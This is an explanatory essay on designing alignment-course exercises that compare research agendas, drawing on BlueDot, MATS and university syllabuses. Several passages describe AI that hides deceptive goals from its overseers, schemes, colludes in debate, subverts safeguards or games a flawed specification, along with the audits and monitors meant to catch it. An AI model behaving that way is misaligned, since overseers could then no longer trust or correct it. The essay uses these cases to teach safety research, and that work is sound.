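# Course exercises that compare rival AI alignment agendas: how to set them, and what they teach

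## What the exercises are and which courses set them

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Researchers disagree about where the difficulty lies and have taken quite different approaches. Some study the internal computations of neural networks, some look for ways to supervise systems whose output people cannot check without help, and others work on the mathematics of idealised agents. Introductory courses now teach these approaches to large numbers of newcomers. BlueDot Impact, a London organisation that runs several such courses free online, says in *Technical AI Safety* that it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022.

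In some of these courses' assignments, participants compare research directions. They may have to explain in writing how one direction would reduce risk, match several directions to the dangers they address, or argue that one deserves more effort than another. Whoever sets these assignments presumably wants participants to learn to judge research for themselves. Participants may instead learn only to repeat what they were taught about it, and it is hard to tell which has happened from a single well-written answer.

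### The basic terms

An *agenda* is a sustained line of research with its own view of the problem and its own methods. Ngo, in *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, the reading list and exercises for a 2022 course, describes agent foundations, an agenda that mainly the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has pursued. Its researchers want better theoretical frameworks for describing AI systems embedded in the real world, and their work has less to do with existing systems than most alignment research has. (AGI, in the course's name, stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI whose cognitive skills are useful across a wide range of tasks.)

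A *threat model* is a step-by-step account of how AI could cause serious harm. One that runs through the third week of Ngo's curriculum is about deception. Developers train a system, and it picks up a goal they did not intend. It deceives them by behaving well while they are checking it. Once they deploy it, they have much less control over what it does to pursue that goal.

A *theory of change* is the chain of steps by which a piece of work should lead to a stated result, with the assumption behind each step. In one theory of change for interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute what they compute, researchers learn to recognise a deceptive goal inside a network. Developers then apply the method to a new model before release, find such a goal, and train it away. The last step assumes that training removes the goal. This is a *critical assumption*, one whose failure would make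 the agenda's theory of change fail. In an exercise for week 6, Ngo raises the worry that the network might instead spread the unwanted cognition around in a form that nobody can detect. A different theory of change for interpretability might still work in that case, because developers who find a deceptive goal could decline to release the model.

A *crux* is a question whose answer would change which agenda a person prefers. For someone undecided between interpretability and agent foundations, a likely crux is whether the first dangerous systems will be deep-learning systems like today's, since researchers disagree about how much agent foundations can help with those. A *framing* is the set of categories, options and criteria a course uses to present the field. Every course needs one, at least to decide what to teach each week.

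### How a course runs

Participants usually read a set of papers and blog posts, write answers to exercises, and then discuss both in a *cohort*, a small group that meets regularly. A *facilitator* leads the discussion. In Ngo's version, groups of four to six people with similar background knowledge met for 90 minutes a week. After the last week of readings, they had four weeks for a project of their own. BlueDot's present courses are shorter. Technical AI Safety takes 30 hours, over six days or six weeks. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* describes a 25-hour course, taken over five days or five weeks. Each unit has two or three hours of reading and writing and a two-hour video call among about eight peers.

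BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (2024), a minute-by-minute script for facilitators of its March 2024 alignment course, shows how participants' written answers can be used in a group call. One session covered scalable oversight, the agenda concerned with supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check directly. Before the session, each participant investigated one approach in an exercise called "Evaluate an approach". In the call, they split into pairs who had studied different approaches. One partner taught for seven minutes, without notes, and then they swapped. The learner had to be able to explain four things from memory afterwards: what the approach is, how it makes human feedback more effective, why it might not work, and how well it would help in the best case. Back in the full group, a few learners explained what their partners had taught them, and the partners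 said whether the summaries were accurate. A brief open discussion followed.

Two of those four points call for judgement, so the activity comes close to evaluating an agenda. But the only formal check is for accuracy, so a learner who accurately reports a weak objection does as well on it as one who accurately reports a strong objection.

The same script includes a voting activity in the governance session. Participants took five minutes to vote, on gut feeling, on whether each of six policy proposals would reduce risk from AI over the next 15 years. They then spent ten minutes in pairs looking for the beliefs behind their differences, and 25 minutes in the full group. Finally, each person wrote down a takeaway, and one suggested prompt was where they had changed their mind. This is a search for cruxes, though the options were policies, such as a ban on publishing the weights of models as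 capable as GPT-4, rather than research agendas. BlueDot replaced these plans in June 2024, so they are evidence about practice before then.

Some groups set no written work. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) describes an eight-week reading group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which teaching assistants lead small weekly sections and participants have no work between meetings. Any comparison of agendas therefore happens in discussion and leaves no text to mark.

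### What the 2022 curriculum asked

Ngo's curriculum is marked obsolete at the top, but it is still worth a close look because every exercise is public in full, which is no longer common. It has 26 numbered exercises: two in the optional introductory week, then three, three, four, five, four, two and three in weeks 1 to 7.

Eighteen of the exercises are concept checks in a broad sense, and none of them requires participants to judge a research proposal. Participants explain why an artificial neuron needs a nonlinear function, name three ways in which the problems of our universe are a narrower class than all possible problems, or say why credible commitments matter in a game-theoretic account of conflict. A few are open-ended, such as one about what humanity has done well and badly in the face of nuclear weapons and pandemics.

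In five of the exercises, participants design or run a test. In the three exercises of week 2, they design a toy experiment to demonstrate that an agent has learnt the wrong goal from a correct reward, a way to find out whether a language model has done so, and a new test for whether a network is planning. In week 3, they question a language model about the steps of some large plan until its answers stop making sense. The week 6 exercise is the most demanding. Participants choose a cognitive trait that researchers can already detect automatically, imagine training a network not to have it, and design an experiment to find out whether the network has learnt an equivalent trait that is harder to detect.

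One more asks for an addition to debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. That leaves two, and they are the nearest the curriculum comes to judging agendas:

- In week 4, participants say whether cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers a person's preferences while the two act in a shared environment, helps with the difficulty of inferring human values from human behaviour.
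- In week 5, they say why even an ideal version of HCH might fail to be aligned, and what assumptions would change that. HCH is the theoretical structure that iterated amplification, a method of training AI on hard tasks by breaking them into easier ones, aims to approach in the limit.

The week 5 question is effectively an exercise in finding critical assumptions, though it isn't labeled as one. Still, each of the two exercises tests only one proposal against one problem. No exercise has participants compare two agendas and choose between them. Another reader might move two or three exercises between the groups (the first one in week 2 is half a concept check), but would still find none that make this comparison.

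Participants could skip even the two exercises that come close to comparing agendas. They had to prepare only one exercise a week, which they chose themselves, and those two depend on optional readings.

Ngo makes the curriculum's comparisons himself. In his notes for week 4, he ranks techniques for learning from people. He writes that imitating human actions gives a system the fewest incentives to misbehave but is the hardest technique to push beyond human ability, while training on human ratings can reward both surprising good behaviour and manipulation. In his introduction to week 5, he writes that debate and amplification have been less well verified on existing problems than the week 4 techniques, but that there are stronger reasons to think they would scale. So the curriculum gave participants comparisons that an exercise might have had them work out themselves.

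The discussion prompts go a little further. One is about how worried participants are about misuse, accidents and structural risk relative to one another, but Ngo told participants that they need not think about the prompts in advance. The real exception is in the project list. One of its dozen ideas is to pick a belief that would change which alignment research the participant wants to do, or whether to do any, review the literature on it, and publish an overall view with the strongest arguments. This is a crux exercise, and the recommended minimum time for it is ten hours. It is not known how many people picked it.

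Concept checks are common in other courses too. Shah and Krakovna's *AGI safety course workbook* contains two exercises for a Google DeepMind course, one of which is a classification quiz. In one example, an agent playing the video game Qbert learns to gain an extra life by luring an enemy off a cliff, and does so over and over forever. Participants decide whether the agent is gaming a flawed specification, pursuing a wrongly generalised goal or failing through lack of competence, or whether they have too little information to tell.

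Designers may set so many quizzes of this kind largely because a quiz can have an answer key, which a comparison of agendas mostly cannot. In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, the head teaching assistant writes that grading is hard, so the staff looked for tasks that are difficult to do but easy to verify. They settled on having students reproduce a headline result from a published paper.

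### What courses set now

BlueDot Impact's course outlines are public, but most of its exercise texts require a login. *Start Contributing*, a unit page from its AGI Strategy course, has a notice that a free account unlocks the full content. For most current exercises, the public can see only a title and sometimes a number of minutes, which give little evidence of what participants have to do.

The course outline shown beside *The technical challenge with AI*, the opening unit of BlueDot Impact's Technical AI Safety course, lists three exercises whose titles sound relevant. "Break the kill chain" (50 minutes) closes the unit on minimising harm. In security work, a kill chain is the series of steps an attacker must complete, so the exercise probably has participants match defences to steps. "Choose your focus" (an hour and 50 minutes) and "Create your 1-pager" (an hour) come in the last unit.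 The choice of focus seems to be about personal fit, since BlueDot tells prospective participants with a research background that they will survey open problems in alignment, interpretability, evaluations and control, and work out which they are "best positioned to work on". Whether an agenda is likely to reduce risk is a separate question, because a good statistician may be well placed to work on one that has little chance of doing so. If a course merges the two questions, it will be hard to tell which one a participant has answered.

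BlueDot Impact makes a stronger promise for AGI Strategy, saying that participants will leave with an opinion on which threats matter and early views on how to solve the problems. The latest course outline, which appears beside a newer version of BlueDot's *Start Contributing*, has a unit on loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse that ends with "Bring the arguments together". The next unit, on strategies, ends with "Examining the objections" and "Your assessment of the situation". These titles suggest that participants are asked to make comparisons. An earlier edition had "Map the threat landscape" and "Prioritising threat pathways" in their place. Only the titles of these items are public.

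The fullest public description of a theory-of-change assignment comes from BlueDot Impact's *Personal Theory of Impact*, a self-paced project for people who have finished AGI Strategy or know the equivalent. Participants spend at least 20 hours over two weeks producing a one- to two-page brief on what they would work on full-time for six months, and why. They also keep a log of whom they spoke to, what they tried or built, what they learnt from each, and what they read. Unusually, the log requires participants to gather evidence that the course did not give them. A reader can also see from it whether a conversation or a failed prototype changed the plan. The assignment is about the participant's own next step, though, so agendas come up only as possible places to work.

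The exercises that seem closest to arguing a case are "Face off" and "Argue it out (with yourself)", both in the unit *The Proposal Landscape* of BlueDot Impact's Frontier AI Governance course. Again, only the titles are public. They suggest that participants take both sides of a question, and the unit's name suggests that the question concerns governance proposals.

At MIT, MAIA's *Research & Careers in Safety* has a learning objective that comes closer to comparing agendas than any exercise above. By the end of week 8, participants should be able to identify the major active agendas in alignment and explain what to consider when judging which problems are tractable, neglected or high-impact. The objective supplies these three criteria, and no assignment accompanies it because the group sets none.

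Universities publish more of their assignments, and none of the syllabuses from 2025 and 2026 considered here has one that compares agendas. The most complete text is in UMass' *CS 690S* (2026), the syllabus of a graduate course on alignment that Scott Niekum teaches at Amherst. Reading critiques make up a fifth of the grade. For each paper, usually two per class, students write a numbered list:

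1. a summary of the main contribution, in about two sentences
2. how the paper differs from prior work
3. one strength and one weakness
4. a question or comment for the class
5. an idea for follow-up work, or a citation to some that exists

Students must show that they "understood and thought critically about the core concepts". This is a sound form for judging a paper, and its second item involves a comparison, but each critique is of a single paper. A student could write forty good critiques without having to say whether interpretability or scalable oversight is the better bet, or what would decide it. Niekum also permits generative AI for everything except the in-class quizzes, so a critique alone is weak evidence of a student's own thinking. He uses the quizzes to check that students have not relied too heavily on the tools.

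In Harvard's CS 2881, which Boaz Barak taught in autumn 2025, students could either extend the replication of a known result for their final project or choose an open-ended one. Open-ended projects were marked partly on whether they had a meaningful theory of change, along with well-considered evaluations and a proper literature review. About two weeks after receiving the assignment, students wrote a one-page proposal and met a teaching assistant. According to the head assistant, the staff did not always have marking rubrics ready when they set the work, so students partly had to guess what counted as "meaningful".

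The best public specification of threat mapping is in *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026), which describes a seven-week graduate course at a Japanese university with 35 students in seven groups and no programming. For the final project, each group picks a topic and sets out the risks, the people affected, the harms, an evaluation method, success criteria, and a rationale for its proposed mitigation. Staff grade the clarity of the risk analysis, the fit of the evaluation methods, the quality of evidence and argument, and the communication. Students therefore have to connect a danger to a response and defend the connection. The dangers are mostly those of current products, such as invented facts or attacks through malicious prompts, and the responses are tests and safeguards rather than the research agendas an alignment course would cover. *Beyond Prompting* also tabulates how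 nine other offerings assess students, including courses at Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon. The table lists readings, essays, presentations, coding assignments and projects, but no comparison of research agendas. However, the paper describes its survey as illustrative, and the one-line entries could omit a lot of detail.

The assignments that fit one of the three kinds sort as follows.

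| Kind | Assignment | What participants compare or defend | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a theory of change | BlueDot Impact, Personal Theory of Impact | Their own plan for six months | Full description |
| Stating a theory of change | Harvard CS 2881, open-ended final project | Their own research project | Outline and some criteria |
| Mapping threat models | Tan and colleagues, final project | Risks, tests and mitigations | Full description |
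| Mapping threat models | BlueDot Impact, "Break the kill chain" | Probably defences against steps of an attack | Title and minutes |
| Advocacy | BlueDot Impact, "Face off" and "Argue it out (with yourself)" | Probably governance proposals | Titles |

The third column lists no established alignment agenda that participants must defend or attack against a rival. An instructor who wants such an exercise will have to build one, most likely by adapting one of these forms or borrowing from outside the introductory courses, for instance from the strategy discussions at MATS, a training programme for researchers.

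### Two hypotheses about what participants learn

*Evaluation* means judging an agenda by reasons and evidence that the participant found or tested, and revising the judgement when these change. *Rehearsal* means reproducing categories, arguments or rankings that the course supplied. The two rival hypotheses are that comparison exercises train evaluation and that they produce rehearsal, perhaps very polished rehearsal.

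Nobody seems to have run a controlled study that could show whether students learn to reason or only to repeat good arguments. Courses do have participants' own reports. In the Japanese course, 19 of the 35 students answered a survey, and 16 of those said they had at least somewhat achieved the aim of reasoning about ethics and safety. At Harvard, 21 of 69 students answered an informal questionnaire. The head assistant used ChatGPT to summarise the answers, and a fairly strong theme in the summary was that students wanted more encouragement to challenge contested claims in the field. Both results are compatible with either hypothesis, because a person who has learnt to repeat a good argument fluently will also feel that they have learnt to reason.

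Performance on the agendas the course covers does little to distinguish the two hypotheses, since both predict good answers there. They make different predictions about *transfer*, which means applying what someone learnt in an exercise to a case the course did not cover.

Suppose a participant has finished a course on interpretability, evaluations, control and scalable oversight, and then receives two pages on an agenda the course didn't cover: Steven Byrnes's work on brain-like AGI, which draws on neuroscience to understand how future AI systems might behave and how to make them safe. If the exercises taught her to evaluate agendas, she should be able to reconstruct the steps from this research to a safer outcome without a template that names them. She should notice that much of the agenda's value depends on future systems learning in something like the way brains do, and say what evidence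 would make that more or less likely. She should think less of the agenda if she is told that the leading systems will almost certainly work nothing like a brain. Hearing only that a famous laboratory has taken it up should hardly change her verdict, unless she can explain why that is evidence of the agenda's value.

If the exercises produced rehearsal, she will probably file the agenda under the nearest heading she knows. The obvious one is interpretability, where Ngo listed Byrnes among the optional readings. She will then raise her course's objection to interpretability, whether or not it applies, and rank the agenda wherever her course ranked interpretability. The news about brains won't change her verdict, because she didn't base it on that. Members of her cohort should also raise much the same objections as she does, while people from a course with a different framing should raise different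 ones, with both groups following what they were taught more closely than the two pages.

When a course supplies the criterion, a student's answer can contain both rehearsal and evaluation. Barak, in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), tells prospective students to ask of every safety intervention whether it would work better or worse as AI systems scale in resources, capability and influence. A student who asks this about Byrnes's agenda is using the course's criterion, which looks like rehearsal. But she may find the answer herself, and she may notice that the question fits a training method better than a body of theory. Both count as evaluation on the definitions above, even though the question was not hers, so whoever marks the answer has to look at the parts separately.

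The evaluation hypothesis predicts that participants assess an unfamiliar agenda better after the exercise than before it, and better than similar people who spent the same hours on the readings alone. A good answer after the exercise would not be enough to show that the exercise helped, because people who apply for these courses have often read about AI already, and some could have given a strong critique of Byrnes's proposal before the first session.

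## Writing out an agenda's theory of change

Participants need to be able to explain how an agenda would reduce risk before they can compare it with a rival, so writing out a single agenda's theory of change is a sensible first exercise. The method comes from people who evaluated social programmes, and it is older than any AI safety course.

### Where the method comes from

In the early 1990s, American foundations were funding initiatives that simultaneously worked on health care, schools, social services and redevelopment in poor neighbourhoods. Evaluators mostly measured outcomes. Weiss (1995), in *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, proposed that evaluators first write down the "theories of change" behind an initiative in as much detail as possible, then collect data on each step to find out where the theory failed.

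Weiss's simplest example is a job-training programme for disadvantaged young people, which she splits into 15 small steps. Young people have to hear about the programme, sign up, attend regularly, learn what the trainers teach and then look for work. Jobs with adequate pay have to exist nearby, employers have to hire them, and they have to stay. If nine in ten got past each step, only about one in five would reach the end. Losses like these help explain why, as Weiss reports, even the best programmes of this kind raise employment among participants by perhaps 5 to 10 percent.

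She also lists explanations of youth unemployment that the programme's sponsors may not have considered, such as a shortage of entry-level jobs or a lack of transport and child care. If the real cause is a shortage of jobs, the programme will fail however well the recruiting and teaching go.

When Weiss asked people who ran such programmes to spell out their theories, they began to notice what she calls "leaps of faith". Some found this as valuable as the results of the evaluation. Teachers presumably hope for the same effect, but newcomers to alignment know an agenda only from reading about it, while the people Weiss worked with knew their programmes from running them.

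A bigger difference is that Weiss's evaluator can count how many trainees turn up, while most theories of change in alignment end with steps that involve AI systems nobody has built. A participant can't check those steps and can only say what would count as evidence against them.

Some evaluators have criticised the method too. Ten years after a later chapter by Weiss, Rogers (2007) found in *Theory-Based Evaluation* that programme theory was commonly used, but often simplistically. Weitzman and Silver, in *Facing the Challenge of Evaluating a Complex, Multi-Site Initiative*, note that some researchers doubt whether the approach can deal with rival hypotheses. Every step may happen on schedule while something else produces the outcome. Interpretability has a version of this problem, discussed below.

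### What happened at MATS

The term probably reached AI safety through grant-making, since funders want to know how the work they pay for is supposed to help. MATS, a training programme for researchers, required each of the 60 scholars in its summer 2023 research phase to submit a plan halfway through. The plan had to set out the threat model behind the research, a theory of change to address it, and a concrete project. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) gives easier grant-writing as one of three reasons for the requirement. Many scholars reused parts of their plans when they applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for this kind of research.

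One staff member and seven alumni marked the plans. The average was 74 out of 100, and scholars tended to lose the most points on the threat model and the theory of change. MATS later wrote that its scholars had been "much better" at writing concrete research plans than at explaining the theory of change. The programme had accepted about 15% of applicants, and nearly a quarter of the scholars had a PhD or were working on one, so technical ability doesn't seem to be enough for this task.

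The evidence is fairly weak, though. Rocket and colleagues say that some scholars neglected the plan because they already had funding or did not want to stay on, and that some mentors told scholars to put their research first. A scholar in a hurry will find the project section the easiest, because she needs a project plan anyway. The retrospective also gives no separate marks for the sections. But scholars' own ratings point the same way, since they rated their improvement in developing a theory of change at 5.9 out of 10, compared with 7.2 for technical skills.

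For its next cohort, in winter 2023–24, MATS ran seven weekly discussions of AI safety strategy, each on a crux for prioritising research, such as how AGI will arise or how hard alignment is. Some of the questions would work as written exercises. In week 2, scholars identify the premises of an argument that AI could defeat humanity, and say which of them would have to be false for the conclusion to fail. In week 6, after reading optimists and pessimists about regulation, they say what observation or experiment would change their minds.

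The task closest to a theory of change comes in week 4. It uses a diagram from a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, posted as *AI alignment landscape*. Christiano divides the problem of making AI go well into making it aligned, making it competent, and coping with its impacts. A lower box covers reducing the "alignment tax", which is what developers give up to make a system safe. Scholars say which boxes their own research feeds into, whether it could help with more than one, and which important boxes are missing.

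Scholars can answer the first part without much thought. As MATS points out, the alignment tax is the obvious box for alignment research to feed into, but naming it doesn't explain how a project would reduce the tax. The question about missing boxes is better because the answer isn't in the diagram. A scholar in agent foundations, for instance, will find no box for research that clears up confused concepts, so she has to argue that there should be one and work out what it would feed into.

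The series got a mixed reception. MATS enrolled scholars in the groups unless they opted out, but reports that the median scholar attended four of the seven discussions. Just over half would have preferred fewer discussions, and another 5.7% would have preferred many fewer. Many wanted stronger facilitation. One found it hard to spare half a day for the reading and discussion as deadlines approached. MATS decided to make the groups opt-in for the next cohort.

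The winter cohort's research plans got median marks of 15 out of 20 for the threat model, 32 out of 40 for the theory of change and 32 out of 40 for the planned activities. The earlier gap between the last two had apparently closed. MATS says that the discussions might have helped, but the same cohort also had a workshop on theories of change and a revised assignment modelled on the Long-Term Future Fund's application form. The scholars were different, and the markers may have been too. Scholars also rated themselves on four skills at the start and the end, and their rating for theory of change rose the least, by 1.25 points out of 10. These results are compatible with rehearsal, in which scholars learn what a good theory of change looks like to a marker.

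### The procedure

A course can set the exercise in five steps.

1. *Name the outcome.* It must be something that could clearly happen or fail to happen. "AI becomes safer" is too vague. "A leading developer has a new model that would deceive its overseers, and does not release it in that state" will do.
2. *Work back to the research result.* Ask what would have to happen just before the outcome, then just before that, until you reach something a research team could produce. People who start from the research are liable to stop at a published paper.
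3. *Write the assumption under each step*, meaning whatever has to be true for this step to follow from the previous one.
4. *Mark the critical assumption.*
5. *Say what observation would refute it*, and who could make that observation.

Designers can also run the exercise from the other end. BlueDot Impact listed both directions as options in its December 2024 planning notes for its AI safety strategy. One was to collect stories in which AI goes well and work out how they could come true. Another was to start from a risk and write out the steps that would lead to harm, which is a way of building a threat model.

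The fourth step is likely to cause the most trouble. In a simple chain every step is necessary, so every assumption looks critical. A useful test is whether the plan could still work if the assumption were false. The assumption that training removes a deceptive goal isn't critical if developers can withhold the model instead, but the assumption that they can find the goal is critical, because they have no alternative if they miss it. If several assumptions are critical by this test, the participant should mark the one she doubts most.

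For interpretability audits, the result might look like this. All the numbers are invented.

| Step | Assumption | Probability, given the steps above |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers develop an audit that reveals deceptive goals in the most capable models | Such goals leave a trace inside the network that people can recognise | 0.3 |
| The developer runs the audit before release | The audit is affordable, and the developer allows enough access and time | 0.6 |
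| The developer withholds or repairs a model that fails | Commercial pressure doesn't override the result | 0.5 |

The first assumption is the critical one. To test it, a team could train hidden goals into several large models and hand them to auditors who don't know what the goals are. If the auditors can't find the goals, even with more time than a real developer would give them, the assumption is very doubtful. Success would be less informative, since a goal that researchers planted may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

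### What the numbers can and cannot do

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.09, a 9% chance that audits lead to the stated outcome. Oversight by debate between AI systems could lead to the same outcome. Using invented numbers again, there is a 0.4 chance that researchers find a form of debate in which judges reliably reach true answers on questions they couldn't settle alone. Given that, there is a 0.7 chance that developers use it on their best models. Given both, there is a 0.4 chance that it exposes a deceptive model in time, which requires, among other things, that the debaters don't collude. The product is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.112, or about 11%, slightly higher than for audits.

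A small change in one estimate can reverse this ranking. If the participant raises the probability of the audits' first step from 0.3 to 0.4, the product for audits becomes 0.12 and audits rank above debate. The switch happens at about 0.37. Hardly anyone can tell a 35% chance of a research breakthrough from a 40% one, so this calculation is not a good reason to prefer debate.

The calculation can still help people find their crux. Suppose two participants agree on every number except the first one for audits, which one puts at 0.3 and the other at 0.4. They now know that they disagree about whether deceptive goals leave recognisable traces, and they can stop arguing about commercial pressure. A marker should therefore assess the reasons behind each number and what would change it, and give little weight to the product.

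Each probability after the first has to be conditional, meaning that the participant estimates it on the supposition that the earlier steps have succeeded. For three steps A, B and C, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Participants who forget this can be badly wrong. Suppose a developer would run an audit with probability 0.6 if a good method existed, but only 0.2 if the available methods were poor. With a 0.3 chance of a good method, the overall chance of an audit is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32. A participant who puts 0.32 in the second row gets 0.3 × 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.048, roughly half the correct figure of 0.09, because she has counted the possibility of a poor method twice.

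The number of steps also affects the result, though it shouldn't. The second step for audits could become three: the method is cheap enough to run on a full-size model, the developer gives the auditors access, and the audit finishes before the release date. A participant might think 0.8 is generous for each. But 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, which is lower than the 0.6 for the single step, and the product for the whole chain falls from 0.09 to about 0.077. Audits now look worse only because she described them in more detail.

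Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the general error the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Someone lists many stages an outcome must pass through, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them into a tiny number. Almost anything can look improbable this way. Yudkowsky's standard example is from 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 50% chance at each of six stages, and so about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably a strong one, so his chance at the fifth should be well above 50%. Trump's win does not prove the estimate wrong, since 2% events do happen. Yudkowsky also thinks that people are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 1, and that they leave out other routes to the outcome.

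The multiplication itself is sound, since an outcome that needs three things to happen cannot be more likely than the least likely of the three. People who refuse to break an outcome into stages risk overestimating it, because added details tend to make a story feel more plausible while making it less probable. The remedy is to check the parts against the whole. If 0.6 was right for the second step, the three smaller steps must average about 0.84. A participant who writes 0.8 for each has to decide whether her first figure was too high or her new ones are too low, and explain why. She should also ask whether the outcome could come about by a route she left out. An exercise that requires this check can teach participants something from the fallacy. Without the check, those who write longer chains will think worse of the agenda they know best.

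### When the answer is already in print

The wording of the exercise matters a lot, because anyone can look up a finished theory of change for most agendas. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is a catalogue of current agendas, meant partly to help new researchers see their options and the standing critiques. For most agendas it has a paragraph headed "Theory of change", often followed by a list of critiques. Arb Research says that it spent only about two hours on each entry and that its staff are specialists in almost none of the work, but the paragraphs are fluent enough for a student to hand in.

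Take chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another AI reads the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Here is a sample answer, made up for illustration:

> Models reason in words before they act. A supervisor who reads this reasoning can catch scheming before it does harm. Reading the reasoning is more robust than checking outputs alone. The critical assumption is that the written reasoning is faithful and stays that way under training.

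Everything in this answer, including the point about faithfulness, is already in Arb Research's paragraph, and the critiques that follow include papers on exactly that problem. The answer looks good because it has steps and includes a serious critical assumption. The participant may understand every word of it, but it isn't evidence that she could have found the assumption herself.

Compare a second made-up answer:

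> The published account ends at detection, but detection makes people safer only if someone then stops the model. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor catches every harmful run but also flags 1% of harmless ones, staff will get about 100 false alarms for each real one. I think they would start ignoring the alarms. The theory assumes that alarms are rare enough for people to act on, and I would give it up if staff in a realistic trial dismissed most of the real alarms.

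This participant has found a missing step, shown why it could fail, and described an observation that would change her mind. A specialist could object that a second monitor might filter the alarms, and the invented rates may be far from the truth, but anyone who disagrees with her can see which number to dispute.

The same approach works for data filtering, where developers remove dangerous material from a model's training data so that it never learns, say, how to make a pathogen. Arb Research says this would be more robust than safeguards added after training, but doesn't mention that a model may get the missing knowledge during use, by searching the web or reading a document that a user supplies. A participant who notices this can then ask how much a model can do with a document it has only just read.

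Asking for a list of assumptions doesn't solve the problem either, because a participant could copy a published one. The published theory of change for iterative alignment, the broad family of methods that adjust a model's behaviour through its outputs, consists largely of about ten assumptions, including that models will find it hard to deceive people without practice. It would be harder to copy an answer if the exercise asked which assumptions could fail without undermining the rest.

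A designer could hand out the published paragraph with the assignment and give no marks for anything in it, so that participants have to say what it leaves out. Another option is to set an agenda that has no such paragraph in the 2025 review, such as control. Researchers in that field assume that a model is trying to subvert its safeguards and look for ways to get useful work out of it anyway. Choosing an agenda without a published paragraph helps only a little, since other summaries exist and a chatbot will write a new one in seconds.

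### Nanda and Segerie on interpretability

Two texts on interpretability suit this exercise unusually well. In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, collected about twenty ways the research might reduce risk. One is auditing a system for deception before release, the chain in the table above. Others are improving the feedback that people give a model during training and providing evidence for or against particular threat models. Nanda describes most of them very briefly, so a reader has to work out the steps.

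Charbel-Raphaël Segerie replied in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). Three of his objections apply to audits, and they do so in different ways:

- Auditing models for deception is out of reach for interpretability. This attacks the first step, and anyone it convinces should lower the 0.3.
- Whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. This leaves all three probabilities alone. Suppose that ordinary tests of the model's behaviour would have caught the deception anyway in a third of the cases where audits succeed. The chance that audits make the difference is then 0.06 instead of 0.09.
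- Interpretability could help developers build more capable systems and so add to the danger. This is a cost, and the chain has no place for costs.

The second objection, which evaluators have long known as the problem of rival hypotheses, is the easiest to miss, because a participant can successfully defend each step of her chain and never discover that the research was unnecessary. The five-step procedure is therefore incomplete without a further question about what would happen if nobody did this research.

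It's better to have participants pick one item from Nanda's list and write out its chain before they read Segerie's critique. If they read both texts first, they can produce an answer that looks balanced by summarising Nanda in one half and Segerie in the other. Once they have written the chain, they can go through Segerie's objections and write down which number each one changes, or that it changes none. The most informative answers will probably be about objections that also apply to a rival agenda. For instance, if behavioural tests would catch the deception anyway, debate loses some of its value too. Both texts are a few years old, so participants should check whether newer results on interpretability methods have weakened or strengthened the objections.

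Students can't do this if a course assigns only one side. In its winter 2023–24 reading list, MATS required Evan Hubinger's map of the techniques that interpretability might make possible and made Segerie's critique optional. Scholars who did only that week's required reading saw the agenda's potential but not the case against it.

### Whether to ask for it early

One serious objection to asking newcomers for a theory of change is that it rewards rationalisation. A scholar who is halfway through a project already knows which conclusion she needs, and will look for a chain of reasoning that leads there. At MATS in summer 2023, the marks also counted towards the decision on who could stay for the extension phase, and scholars often sent parts of the same text to a funder. This gave them good reason to hide the weakest link. In the winter cohort, 69% of scholars felt unconfident about submitting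 a grant proposal at the start and 82% felt confident by the end. Confidence in pitching their research is a real benefit to scholars, but it doesn't show that they got better at judging it.

The other objection is that the exercise penalises exploratory work. Arb Research lists an agenda called model psychopathology, the study of strange behaviour in language models, such as their reactions to certain odd fragments of text. Its theory of change is based on an analogy with aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Research on aphasia has taught scientists a lot about normal cognition, and studying strange behaviour in models might similarly inform theories of how models work. This agenda would do badly on the five steps because no one can yet list the steps from an odd reaction to a safer model. A researcher could fairly answer that she'll know them only once she understands the reaction.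 If markers reward complete chains, participants will drift towards agendas with short, obvious routes to an application, whether or not those are the best ones.

I think both objections are right about a polished theory of change used to decide who gets a place or a grant, but much weaker against a rough one that isn't used to decide anything. A course can ask for a first draft written in an hour, mark only how well the participant has identified its weakest point, and ask for a revision later. For exploratory work, the outcome can be an answer to a question instead of a safer model. The participant then names the uncertainty the research would reduce, a decision that depends on it, and a result that would make her stop the work.

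To reduce rationalisation, participants can write about an agenda they have no stake in, or swap drafts so that someone else marks the critical assumption. This is easier in an introductory course than at MATS because most participants have no project to defend yet. BlueDot Impact's Personal Theory of Impact project reintroduces some of the pressure to rationalise, because participants argue for their own plans.

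Nobody appears to have compared people who write a theory of change early with people who write one late. One scholar from the summer 2023 cohort reported becoming "more critical about thinking if what I'm doing fixes anything". This is a single self-report, but it describes the purpose of the exercise. Waiting also makes it harder to judge the work impartially, because a scholar who has already spent six months on it has more reason to conclude that it helps.

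## Mapping threat models to agendas

In a mapping exercise, participants list several dangers, match agendas to them, and see where the agendas overlap and which dangers none of them addresses, whereas a theory of change traces how one agenda could lead to a safer outcome. The way participants divide up the dangers can decide which agenda comes out best, even if they judge every agenda carefully. Yet the result tends to look more objective than an essay, especially if it contains numbers.

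### The procedure

1. *List the threat models.* Three or four are plenty for a first attempt.
2. *Break each one into steps*, so that harm occurs only if every step does.
3. *Mark the step at which each agenda would act.*
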